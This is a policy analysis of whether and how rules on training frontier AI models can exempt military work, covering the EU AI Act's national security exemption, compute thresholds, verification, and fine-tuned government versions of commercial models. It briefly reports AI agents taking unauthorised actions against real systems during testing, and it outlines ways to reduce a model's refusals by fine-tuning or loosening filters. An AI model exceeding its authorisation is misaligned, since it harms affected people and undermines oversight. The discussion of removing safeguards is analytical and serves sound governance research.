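Under a use-based exemption, the company also gains little by describing its training run as military, because it still has to meet its duties for the base model. The ministry then gets a model that the company has already evaluated. If military training were exempt instead, that description could free the company from testing a model that millions of civilians will use.

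Vogiatzoglou suspects that the exemption may also have little practical effect because of cost. She argues that a supplier with both national security and police customers would need two kinds of system to benefit from it, one that complies with the Act and one that doesn't, and developing the second may not pay. Her argument is even stronger for a base model whose training run costs about a billion dollars.

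Civilian rules still affect the military, however. The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, says that civilian regulation shapes the market the defence community buys from, although that community seems to assume that exemptions will insulate it. Defence officials may dislike this, but any serious rule on commercial training would create the same problem.

Supporters also have a reasonable case for exempting the military uses themselves. Recital 24 describes international law as the better framework for lethal force. Gambula points out that military systems already have to meet other standards in practice, including those for how armed forces buy, certify and operate them. An assessment designed for recruitment software would not establish whether a targeting program can distinguish soldiers from civilians.

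All of this assumes that a country has rules on training, which the exemption would leave in place. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Across the sample, prohibitions concerned what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. In a country that regulates only uses, exempting military use would free military AI from all of those rules.

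### Where the boundary fails

The hardest boundary to draw in the Act may be between national security, which is exempt, and public security, which is not. The Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including from terrorism. EU law defines public security in similar terms. The court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is. Vogiatzoglou objects that a developer can't apply this test in advance, when it places a system on the market.

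ECNL makes the same point with the example of an investigation tool, whose developer will not build one version for organised drug crime and another for a bomb threat.

Governments have a reason to exploit this uncertainty. The Act prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing terrorist attacks. An intelligence agency can use the same software for national security without those limits. ECNL warned that governments could bring back prohibited systems by invoking national security. It cited the Pegasus spyware, which was nominally for national security but which governments allegedly also used for law enforcement.

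The Commission tries to limit the exemption by keeping all police work under the Act, including work against threats to public security. It also says that the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, always fall under the Act. The status of national border guards is less clear, and critics cited by Vogiatzoglou fear that governments will stretch the exemption to include them.

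The Court of Justice might narrow the AI Act's exemption. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it held that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity and that EU law applies when a state imposes obligations on private companies. Vogiatzoglou argues that the AI Act contradicts this ruling by exempting private contractors too. A decision against the exemption would matter greatly for general-purpose models because private companies supply nearly all of them.

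Other critics worry about military systems that later enter civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that checking a system at that point is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected its data and trained the model. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned that systems trained under military conditions may not meet civilian standards, and that constant updates would require constant monitoring.

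Their objection is weaker for a tuned version of a commercial model, because the company should already have documented the base model. It still applies fully to the tuning, which may involve secret data. This problem is growing because developers now add more of a model's skills after pre-training.

Military and civilian AI work already overlap considerably. Besliu describes two AI projects funded by the European Defence Fund, FaRADAI (€18 million) and EU-GUARDIAN (€13.5 million), that involve companies that also have civilian products. No EU institution has the authority to track what happens to such systems once the projects end. Besliu found no case of either project's technology reaching civilian customers, so this gap in oversight is not yet evidence of harm.

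Outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a use is really military. Article 2(3) does not require a ministry to notify anyone when it relies on the exemption. A regulator that suspected a civilian use might need access to a classified network to prove it. The developer may not know either. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, could not say whether its tools had played a part in an airstrike. Vogiatzoglou expects enforcement to vary between member states.

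Several critics would deal with this by regulating military uses separately. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) proposes a European agreement on military AI modelled on the Act's risk categories. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, calls for the EU to bring its civilian and military rules closer together. ECNL wanted governments to show that each national security exemption was necessary and proportionate. Any of these proposals could work alongside a use-based exemption, although a separate military regime would still need inspectors with security clearance.

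Some harms happen before anyone puts a model to use. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real systems and people during testing. A thief could also steal a model's weights before the first customer receives the model. An exemption for military use does not excuse the developer in such cases, but the developer is answerable only if it already had a duty.

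Under the AI Act, whether anyone has duties while a model is being trained can depend on what happens to it later. Article 2(8) exempts research and development before release, although providers of the largest models must manage risks throughout the lifecycle, including before they place a model on the market. If a ministry trains a model for itself and the model never reaches the market, it may turn out that nobody had those duties during training. The period without clear duties could be long. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and a ministry might never release its model.

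## Why a training run cannot be sorted by its purpose

A law could settle the status of military training by exempting every training run whose purpose is defence. For general-purpose models, such an exemption would cover either nearly every run or almost none. The argument has four premises:

1. An exemption needs a criterion that someone can check when the rule applies.
2. Pre-training a general-purpose model takes the same chips, data and methods whatever the model is for.
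3. The capabilities that a rule on training aims at exist once training ends.
4. Anyone who holds a trained model can copy it and give it a new purpose at little cost.

If all four premises are true, "for defence" describes only what the developer plans to do with the model, which can change as soon as training ends. Each premise faces a serious objection, and some of these objections succeed for particular kinds of model or rule.

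### What an inspector can check, and when

A rule on training has to work before or during the run, because duties such as securing the weights or notifying a regulator lose much of their value if a developer can put them off until afterwards. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes the same point about treaties. If inspectors discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. An inspector would therefore need to know in the first weeks of pre-training whether a run is exempt.

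People who design checks on AI training mostly avoid the question of purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that the ideal rule would ban dangerous development directly, but that nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to write it. The paper therefore proposes checking whether chips are being used for a large training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes prohibiting runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval for those above 10^22. Inspectors would first determine whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one.

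Harack, Trager and colleagues (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025) think that states could verify rules on data-centre computation within a few years if they tried seriously. Even then, an inspector would learn what the chips had computed but not why. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to produce evidence of what a cluster of chips has done, but leaves open which computations a rule should allow.

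The best evidence of a training run's purpose is probably paperwork, such as the contract a ministry signs to commission a model. Within one country this might be enough, because an auditor with a security clearance could confirm that the ministry ordered and paid for the run.

Such documents may prove little about the purpose of a training run. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts show that each company had a military customer, but not that any particular training run took place for that customer. The American public has seen only redacted copies, and the government would probably not show a rival more than it shows its own citizens. Making an exemption depend on a document also gives companies and ministries a reason to write one.

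### The same run for a bank or an air force

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) rated the inputs to a general-purpose model by how well each separates civilian from military work. Data rated "low" and algorithms "very low". Computing power was the most promising, but chips that model the climate can also run simulations for military planners. Daley adds that a single cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

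Narrow military models are a counterexample. A developer who wants a model only to recognise armoured vehicles will train it on labelled pictures of them, and the result can't draft an email. Both the data and the finished model make the purpose plain. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists many military systems that use AI. They include Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its targets and can reportedly find them itself. They also include Defense Llama, a language model from Scale AI, so armed forces use both narrow and general models.

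An exemption by purpose could work for narrow models, but it would add little. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) points out that compute thresholds do not reach models built for one military task, even though such models are often better at it than general ones. It also notes that Gospel and Lavender, the Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza, are not general-purpose models. A rule that applies from 10^26 FLOP would leave out a drone's target-recognition model even without a defence exemption.

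The exemption would matter more under a much lower threshold, such as the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. Drafters could then limit the exemption to models that fail a test of general ability. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests leaving narrow systems, such as autonomous drones, to separate agreements.

Secret training data might also mark a run as military. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that controls should concentrate on data, because AI's hardware and software are fairly ordinary and the training data is the distinctive part. For a general-purpose model, regulators would have to decide how much secret data is enough. The earlier example of a run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP used 83 trillion tokens, so a billion tokens of intelligence reports would make up about 0.001% of its data. If that qualifies, any company can obtain the exemption by accepting a small amount of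 secret data from a ministry. If most of the data has to be secret, hardly any general-purpose model will qualify, because these models get their breadth from enormous amounts of ordinary text.

An outsider also can't read the secret data to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats much of verification as identifying the models, data and code that a developer used while keeping them confidential. Such methods might one day let an inspector confirm the share of secret data without seeing any of it, but someone would still have to choose the percentage.

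The location of a training run shows who controls it, but not what the model is for. An inspector could sort runs by location if all military training, and no commercial training, took place in listed government data centres. This is the best case for exempting training, because a classified building is easier to recognise than classified data and can be identified from the first day. But the state can add any data centre to its list, including one that a company uses to train a model for the public.

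### What exists when training ends

Rules on training usually address what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon or break into computers. The model has these abilities whoever owns it. Hickey's example is a model trained to assist with medical diagnosis, which could also help army medics decide whom to treat first.

A growing part of a model's skill comes from post-training, so the claim that capabilities exist once training ends is too strong if "training" means pre-training alone. Daley also notes that letting a model compute for longer during use can add abilities without a new training run, and he therefore regards training compute as a warning sign rather than a measure of capability. The argument depends only on a weaker claim, that pre-training leaves the developer with a broadly capable model that it can improve for much less than the original cost. This is still true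 for most models, though it will hold less well if post-training continues to grow.

Rules to prevent mass surveillance or restrict weapons that choose their own targets don't need to cover training, because the harm comes from what people do with a system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply stricter oversight to a military system that depends on machine learning if that machine learning brings risks specific to AI and contributes to decisions about lethal force. Officials could apply both criteria to a finished system without knowing why anyone trained the model inside it.

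Rules that apply only to a model's use need no exemption for training. But they are hard to verify for other reasons. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, states could verify restrictions on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited degree. Such rules also do not cover thefts or accidents that happen before anyone uses the model.

Copying a model is the cheapest step in putting it to military use. If each parameter takes one byte, a model with a trillion parameters fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Adapting the copy for military use costs more. Hickey lists further research, military hardware, testing and compatibility with existing defence systems among the expenses. The Pentagon took about six months to move most of its classified work from Claude to other models.

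This is a good reason to doubt claims of instant conversion. But an army would have to do most of the same work to install a model trained for it alone, and an army that converted an existing model would not have to repeat a training run that cost a billion dollars.

### Six training runs and three tests

Suppose a rule applies to training runs above 10^26 FLOP but exempts those "for defence". Suppose also that companies plan six runs above that threshold in one year, and that five of the companies have defence customers.

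| Run | Computation (10^26 FLOP) | Expected civilian revenue | Expected defence revenue | Defence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | $9,800 million | $200 million | 2% |
| B | 5 | $4,950 million | $50 million | 1% |
| C | 3 | $1,900 million | $100 million | 5% |
| D | 2 | $800 million | $200 million | 20% |
| E | 2 | $200 million | $300 million | 60% |
| F | 2 | $1,000 million | $0 | 0% |

Exempting every run that is partly for defence would exempt five of the six runs, and those five account for 90% of the computation. The rule would cover only F, one of the smallest.

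If defence must be the sole purpose, no run is exempt, because all six models have civilian customers. If defence must be the main purpose, measured by revenue, only E's run is exempt, and it accounts for 10% of the computation. The revenue test stops looking like a sensible compromise once the companies and the government respond to it.

How much developers will do to qualify for the exemption depends on what the rule requires. Suppose it requires testing and reporting that cost $50 million per run. Under the "partly for defence" test, F's developer can avoid that cost by selling the ministry a $1 million subscription, and all six runs are then exempt.

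The sole-purpose test works better. Model A's developer would have to give up $9.8 billion in civilian revenue to save $50 million, so it would comply. But if the rule prohibited training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the exemption would be the only legal way to train model A. The developer could train it with the ministry as the sole customer and start selling copies to the public a year later.

Drafters could withdraw the exemption at the first civilian sale, but by then the run would be over. They could instead permanently ban civilian use of the model, but the ban would also need to cover civilian models that the company later trained on the military model's outputs. Under a treaty, the government that had wanted the run would also enforce the ban.

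A ministry could also commission a seventh run with no civilian customers. The sole-purpose test would exempt it, although it may be the run that rival governments most want a treaty to cover.

The revenue test relies on a forecast, because revenue arrives after training. The ministry could also make D count as mainly military by raising its payment from $200 million to just over $800 million. For A, it would have to pay an extra $9.6 billion. The cheapest models to exempt are therefore those with little civilian revenue, regardless of their capabilities.

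B's developer might not need any extra defence money for the model to be classed as military. If it published the weights for free and made its money from advertising, the model would have no civilian revenue, and the ministry's $50 million would be 100% of its sales. The law would then class B as military, even though millions of civilians could be using it. With B, D and E exempt, the rule would not cover 45% of the computation.

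### Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual-use arms control

A rule that exempts military training gives companies a reason to present civilian work as military. Arms control has long faced the reverse problem, because governments have a reason to disguise military work as civilian when a treaty limits a weapon but permits similar civilian products. Both the rule and the treaty require an outsider to tell military work from civilian work.

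In "Dual Use Deception", a 2023 article in the journal *International Organization*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined when outsiders can do this. Their theory rests on two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military form from its civilian one. This depends on how the technology looks, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert a civilian version into a military one. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy.

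Inspectors have to look closely to detect cheating when distinguishability is low, and if integration is also high, looking closely reveals secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Governments can often cope with one of these problems, but Vaynman and Volpe call the combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

They tested the theory on 24 military technologies. Some of these changed category over time, which produced 29 cases.

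| Military and civilian forms | Integration | Cases | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with few technical obstacles |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Some agreements, either narrow or with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Warships, combat aircraft | Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none |
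| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

The only agreement in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems.

Rockets and satellites are the most persuasive cases because each changed category while the rival countries stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to freeze their missile forces. Soviet military and civilian rockets shared boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two sides were putting missiles in hardened underground silos, and their civilian rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

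Satellites, by contrast, became harder to sort by purpose. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union banned strategic weapons in orbit without inspections, because American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from an armed one. During the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile, and one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to put the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

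### Where general-purpose models fit

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that militaries can convert civilian AI to military use within hours, and that inspectors would need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. Hickey agrees that general-purpose models are highly integrated and that military and civilian ones are usually hard to tell apart, but he thinks the difficulty varies with the stage of development.

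The historical evidence for this conclusion is indirect. Vaynman and Volpe counted only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, leaving out components such as microprocessors and technologies such as electricity that improve other equipment. A general-purpose model is more like electricity than a warship. They say that including such technologies would have strengthened their result, because no international agreement limits them, but admit that governments would have gained little from limiting them. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, so the pattern is a reason for pessimism about AI treaties but falls well short of proof that they must fail.

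*The Manhattan Trap* uses the same theory to reach a more hopeful conclusion about the largest projects. It accepts that a treaty on AI in general would probably fail, but argues that a project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would stand out from most civilian AI because of its enormous data centres. Superintelligence also wouldn't be embedded in the economy before it was built. The paper acknowledges that its case would weaken if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computation.

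An outsider may be able to tell very large training runs from smaller ones, but can't infer a run's purpose from its size, because a very large run can serve both a bank and an air force. The argument from size therefore supports covering all runs above a threshold, but not exempting some of them by purpose.

If rules cover every training run above a size threshold, nobody has to sort runs into military and civilian, but inspectors would still see things that governments want to hide. Daley warns that someone checking a run's size could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which data centres support national security work.

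### What could make military training recognisable

Missiles became easier to recognise because governments put them in silos to survive an attack, not because a treaty required it. Vaynman and Volpe think deliberate choices could also make military AI easier to recognise. They suggest in Kreps and colleagues that armed forces could use separate hardware, isolated networks, special training data and "watermarks" that identify a model as military. Under their proposal, a "cartel" of leading states and companies would set the standards and make others follow them.

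*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers devices that would enforce rules on the chips themselves. They might stop ordinary chips from being used to train models on dangerous biological data, limiting such training to controlled facilities. More speculatively, a device might detect that its chip is operating a military drone and lock it.

Most of these measures would identify a finished system or a specialised kind of training. A chip inside a drone receives signals about flight and targets, whereas a chip in a pre-training run helps train a model to predict the next fragment of ordinary text. Vaynman and Volpe want watermarks to stop armies from passing off military systems as civilian, but if a watermark also exempted the developer from regulation, companies would want it on their civilian models.

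Reliably separating military from civilian training would probably require armed forces to train their own base models on their own chips and keep them out of civilian products. That training would be easier to recognise, and inspecting it would expose fewer commercial secrets. Khlaaf and colleagues also think it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models, though their reason is that commercial models give adversaries more ways to attack military systems.

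The main obstacle to an army building its own model is cost. By the earlier estimate, it would need more than $11 billion of computing for a model on the scale of Grok 4, but it can buy access to commercial models for far less.

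## Whether a military version of a civilian model counts as development or use

An army can avoid spending $11 billion or more on its own base model by adapting one that a company has already trained. If the law treats the adaptation as part of using the model, an exemption for military end uses covers it. If the law treats it as development, the rules on training still apply, and the army or its supplier may have to test the new version and report on it.

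### What goes into a defence version

Engineers can often get a similar result by changing the model's parameters or by changing only the software, instructions and equipment around the model.

| Aim | How engineers do it | Do the parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Military knowledge | Train the model further on military or classified documents | Yes |
| Military knowledge | Let the model search those documents when it answers | No |
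| Military skills | Fine-tune on worked examples, or reward success at military tasks | Yes |
| Fewer refusals | Fine-tune on examples in which the model complies | Yes |
| Fewer refusals | Rewrite the model's standing instructions, or loosen the filters around it | No |
| New tools | Connect the model to maps, databases or sensors | No |
| Isolated hosting | Copy the model to servers cut off from the internet | No |

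Secrecy is one reason to have a model search classified reports rather than train it on them. A model trained on the reports may later reproduce parts of them, so the whole model has to stay on classified networks. If the model only searches the reports, the secrets stay in a separate database.

The government versions that companies have described publicly differ considerably. ChatGPT Gov differs from ordinary ChatGPT mainly in where it is hosted. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as a customised ChatGPT that can run in Microsoft's government cloud, with administrative controls that help agencies meet security regulations.

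Anthropic's Claude Gov seems to be more than a civilian model put to military use. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that the company "custom-built" it with feedback from national security customers and that it can run in top secret environments. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists better understanding of defence documents, cybersecurity data, and languages and dialects important to national security. The language skills suggest further training, because instructions alone are a poor way to teach a model a dialect.

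Anthropic also says the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". One innocent reason to want this is that a civilian model might mistake a document stamped "secret" for a leak and decline to summarise it, which would make it useless to an intelligence analyst.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The Pentagon wanted something broader from OpenAI. A contract version numbered P00003 contains a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates", but both sides say they never adopted it. OpenAI says it rejected the wording after the Pentagon proposed it in a draft.

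Biddle reports that the records are less clear. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon then confirmed that the version with the clause was the executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

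The February signature doesn't settle the matter, because the two sides may have signed a different text with the same version number. But OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause, so the Pentagon almost certainly wanted such a model, whatever OpenAI signed.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company will not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. The company also keeps control of the filters and monitoring software and supplies the models only through the cloud. It claims that competing AI companies have reduced their safeguards for national security customers and rely mainly on usage policies.

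A model that rarely refuses requests could still satisfy these promises, since safety training can produce a high or a low refusal rate. Outsiders therefore don't know how often the version on the classified networks refuses.

The clause is also hard to classify because engineers can reach the same refusal rate by different methods. If OpenAI fine-tuned the model to comply more often, it would change the parameters, which looks like development. If it only loosened the filters, the model would be the same one civilians use. An officer using the model might not notice which method was used.

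### Three ways to draw the line

The simplest rule is that any change to a model's parameters counts as development. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues similarly define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not prompting. An inspector could apply the rule by comparing digital fingerprints of two model files, without learning what either model can do.

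But this rule covers many harmless changes, such as teaching a model the abbreviations in a supply manual. It also leaves out some serious ones. An army could connect an unmodified model to a weapon, or remove a filter that blocks help with cyberattacks, and neither step would count as development. The rule would also encourage engineers to use software for changes they might otherwise have made through training.

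A second option is to count only changes that use more than a set amount of computation. This spares small adjustments, and the developer can estimate the figure in advance. The trouble is that changing a model's refusals can take very little computation. Suppose engineers fine-tune a model with a trillion parameters on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. By the usual formula, this takes:

6 × 10^12 parameters × 10^8 tokens = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

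This is roughly a millionth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the running example of a company with one base model and two customers. At the chip speed and price used earlier, it would cost about $1,350. Engineers might need more examples or several attempts, but even a hundred times as much computation would be only about a ten-thousandth of the original run.

The remaining option, counting only changes that add a dangerous capability as development, is closest to the reason for regulating training at all. Evaluators would compare the model's test results before and after tuning. A study published by the European Commission's research service proposes a related idea, which is to decide whether a modified model is new by how much its behaviour has changed. Erben and colleagues list that study as a companion to their own.

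Testing military models poses its own problems. The results arrive only after the tuning, and the tests most relevant to an army would probably be secret. A dangerous capability may also be what the army ordered, such as the ability to find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks.

Refusals are a problem for this option too. Good evaluators try to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, so a model that has only stopped refusing could get the same score as before. A rule based only on capability would then class the Pentagon's proposed version as use, even though it would help with requests that the civilian version refuses.

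Drafters could combine the three. Any change to the parameters could require a record of who made it and why. A large amount of computation or a worrying test result would trigger the full duties. Filters and tools would fall under the rules on use, where a military exemption might still apply. This would be more complicated than a single dividing line, but it would avoid treating a $1,350 adjustment and a $280 million training run alike.

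### The European one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed official answer, which depends heavily on who modifies the model.

If the original provider trains the model further, or someone else does so on its behalf, the European Commission regards the result as the same model, and the provider's existing duties continue even if the model is renamed. The Commission explains in its answers to frequently asked questions that all versions descended from one provider's large pre-training run count as one model, because it is currently hard to say which modifications are important enough to create a new one.

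A company that tunes its own model for a defence ministry is still developing a model that the AI Act already covers. Calling the military version a separate product doesn't remove the company's duties, unless the Act's disputed military exemption applies to models as well as systems.

By contrast, an independent organisation that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or large-scale risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission expects modifications to meet this threshold only in exceptional cases, so most organisations that fine-tune a model will not become providers.

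The one-third figure is an indication, and the underlying test is how much the model has changed. A regulator could therefore argue that a change to a model's refusals significantly increased its risk, even if the change took little compute. But a ministry could cite the figure in response, and its argument would be strong for small changes.

Control of the parameters helps establish who modified the model. Suppose a ministry uploads classified examples to a company's cloud service and the tuning runs on the company's computers. The Commission might well treat the company as the modifier because it still controls the parameters, even though the ministry chose the examples. If the ministry downloaded the model and tuned it in its own data centre, the ministry would be the modifier.

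The Commission justifies the one-third rule by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect the model's risks. This is sensible for ordinary customers but less convincing for a ministry with secret data. If the provider can't know what the ministry taught the model, it may be unable to foresee the effect of even a small modification.

### The running example in numbers

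A ministry could do a great deal of tuning before it reached the threshold, which is one third of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 1.67 × 10^26 FLOP. For a model with a trillion parameters, that is equivalent to training on 28 trillion more tokens, and the chips would cost about $375 million.

Scher and colleagues propose a far lower limit. Their draft treaty would require approval and monitoring for post-training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit any above 10^23. The European threshold is nearly 1,700 times as high as the 10^23 limit. For the same model, 10^23 FLOP corresponds to about 17 billion tokens, or $225,000 of chip time.

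The two figures serve different purposes. The Commission wants to avoid burdening the many businesses that adapt models, and a business that exceeds its figure only takes on duties. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. They estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the treaty would prohibit new training. Anyone can download many of these models, so a treaty couldn't realistically stop people from using them, but it could prevent large modifications.

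The table shows how both limits apply to the running example if the company trained the base model before the treaty took effect and the ministry makes the changes itself.

| Change by the ministry | FLOP | Chip cost | Past the EU's one-third line? | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New filters, tools and servers | None for training | None for training | No | Not a training run |
| Refusal tuning on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10^20 | $1,350 | No | Allowed without monitoring |
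| Tuning at 1% of the original computation, as for Llama 3 | 5 × 10^24 | $11 million | No | Prohibited |
| Post-training at DeepSeek R1's share | 1.25 × 10^26 | $280 million | No | Prohibited |
| Reinforcement learning as large as the original run | 5 × 10^26 | $1.1 billion | Yes | Prohibited |

Neither limit affects the refusal tuning. In the rows between refusal tuning and the last row, the two rules give opposite results. A ministry could spend $280 million training a model to plan military operations without crossing the European threshold, while the treaty would prohibit a run costing a thousandth as much.

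The European result also changes if the ministry doesn't know how much computation went into the base model, which is quite possible because developers often keep the figure private. If the ministry can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a threshold of one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Even tuning with 1% of the original computation would exceed this threshold, which is one fiftieth of the one in the running example. The ministry could avoid this by asking the company for the number.

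Even if a ministry's changes to a civilian model count as development, the ministry may still have no duties, because it is doubtful whether a model kept for its own officers is on the market.

### When post-training grows as large as pre-training

Both limits come from a period when post-training was usually a small addition to a model, so it was reasonable to think of tuning as something a customer does to a finished product. Erben and colleagues warn that the link between pre-training computation and capability has weakened, and that frequent updates make it harder to tell new models from modified ones.

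Published figures suggest that post-training's share of computation can rise quickly. R1's post-training used 25% as much computation as the training before it (20% of the total), compared with about 1% for Llama 3. The European threshold for becoming a provider is one third of the original model's training computation. An independent organisation that had made R1 from DeepSeek's base model would have come close to being a provider.

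R1 might even have crossed the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model, DeepSeek-V3, and about 4 × 10^24 for R1, a difference of one third. Rounding alone may explain the gap between this and the 25% figure. But the Commission accepts estimates of training computation within 30% of the true amount, so cases this close will be hard to decide.

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had done reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. If a ministry did the same to a model it had bought, the modification would use three times as much compute as the European threshold.

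The Commission expects more modifiers to become providers as modifications grow, and says it may change its approach. Its threshold will also rise as civilian developers do more post-training, because it is a third of all the compute the original provider used to train the model, including post-training. If the company in the running example added 5 × 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning before selling its model, the threshold would double to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the ministry could make a modification twice as large as before without becoming a provider. A fixed limit like that of Scher and colleagues wouldn't rise with post-training.

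Military post-training could plausibly become frontier development itself. In the running example, a run at R1's share would exceed the American threshold on its own. Its chips would cost $280 million, about 0.03% of the Pentagon's yearly budget. The whole project would cost more, since the ministry would also need experiments, training tasks and people who know how to do this work, but it would still be far cheaper than developing a base model from scratch.

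A military version of a civilian model may be most likely to outperform civilian models in cyber operations. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check automatically whether the model has succeeded. Software can confirm that an attack on a test network worked, but a battle plan is much harder to score. A ministry with realistic copies of enemy networks could therefore train a model to break into them better than any civilian model can, although it might be no better than the original at anything else.

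No public evidence shows that any armed force has carried out such a run. The government versions described so far seem to be more modest. OpenAI keeps its models' parameters under its cloud-only arrangement, so the Pentagon couldn't tune those models on this scale by itself. But a company could do the training on the Pentagon's behalf, and the 2025 contracts already provide for refining frontier models for cybersecurity.

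An exemption for all military tuning would then exempt one of the largest training runs in the world. The exemption might also help the company's civilian products. Developers often use one model's outputs to train another, a method called distillation. Under the Commission's guidelines, the computation used to train the first model doesn't count towards the second model's total, though the computation used to generate private training data does. That makes sense when the first model is itself regulated. If the first model were exempt as a military version, the company could pass some of its skills to a civilian model, and no regulator would have counted the computation that produced them.

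## Exempting state developers

An owner-based exemption covers all training by a state developer, from pre-training to small later adjustments, whatever the model is for. Nobody has to decide whether tuning a model counts as development or use, because an inspector needs to know only who is doing the training.

### What governments would gain

Governments guard their control over their armed forces, and this exemption leaves that control intact. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that countries are more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of their sovereignty. Finke would instead protect sovereignty by letting a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice, about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The limits would apply to the country's own laboratories until it withdrew.

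The exemption also keeps inspectors out of military sites. Harack and colleagues describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which showing a rival evidence of compliance may make a country less secure. Inspectors who visit only companies may learn commercial secrets, but they won't learn how many chips an intelligence agency has.

Ownership seems easy to check, too. Companies have to register, and ministries are usually easy to recognise. An inspector can look up the developer before a training run begins, but cannot look up the run's purpose.

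Supporters can add that military AI has its own diplomatic forums. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that governments have paid it more attention since 2023, at the UN and at a series of summits called REAIM. These talks grew out of a debate about autonomous weapons, so they are better suited to rules on drones than to rules on training general-purpose models. National rules may not cover that training either. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their survey partly because governments often don't publish their rules for it, and when no rule is published, an outsider can't tell whether one exists.

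### A proposal limited to civilian AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the leading proposal of this kind. It proposes that governments create an International AI Organization to certify countries, not companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. To be certified, a country might have to write these bans into its own law, so that it couldn't easily avoid enforcing them.

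The proposal is modeled on aviation regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each country oversees aviation safety, and the United States can ban airlines based in countries that fall short of ICAO standards.

Trager and colleagues count all AI as civilian unless it is "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as military or intelligence work. Whether a model is exempt therefore depends on both who built it and why. Elsewhere they say that the distinction depends on the technology's "application context", which sounds more like an exemption based on use. A model that a company trains for the public and an army later adopts would be civilian under the first version but military under the second.

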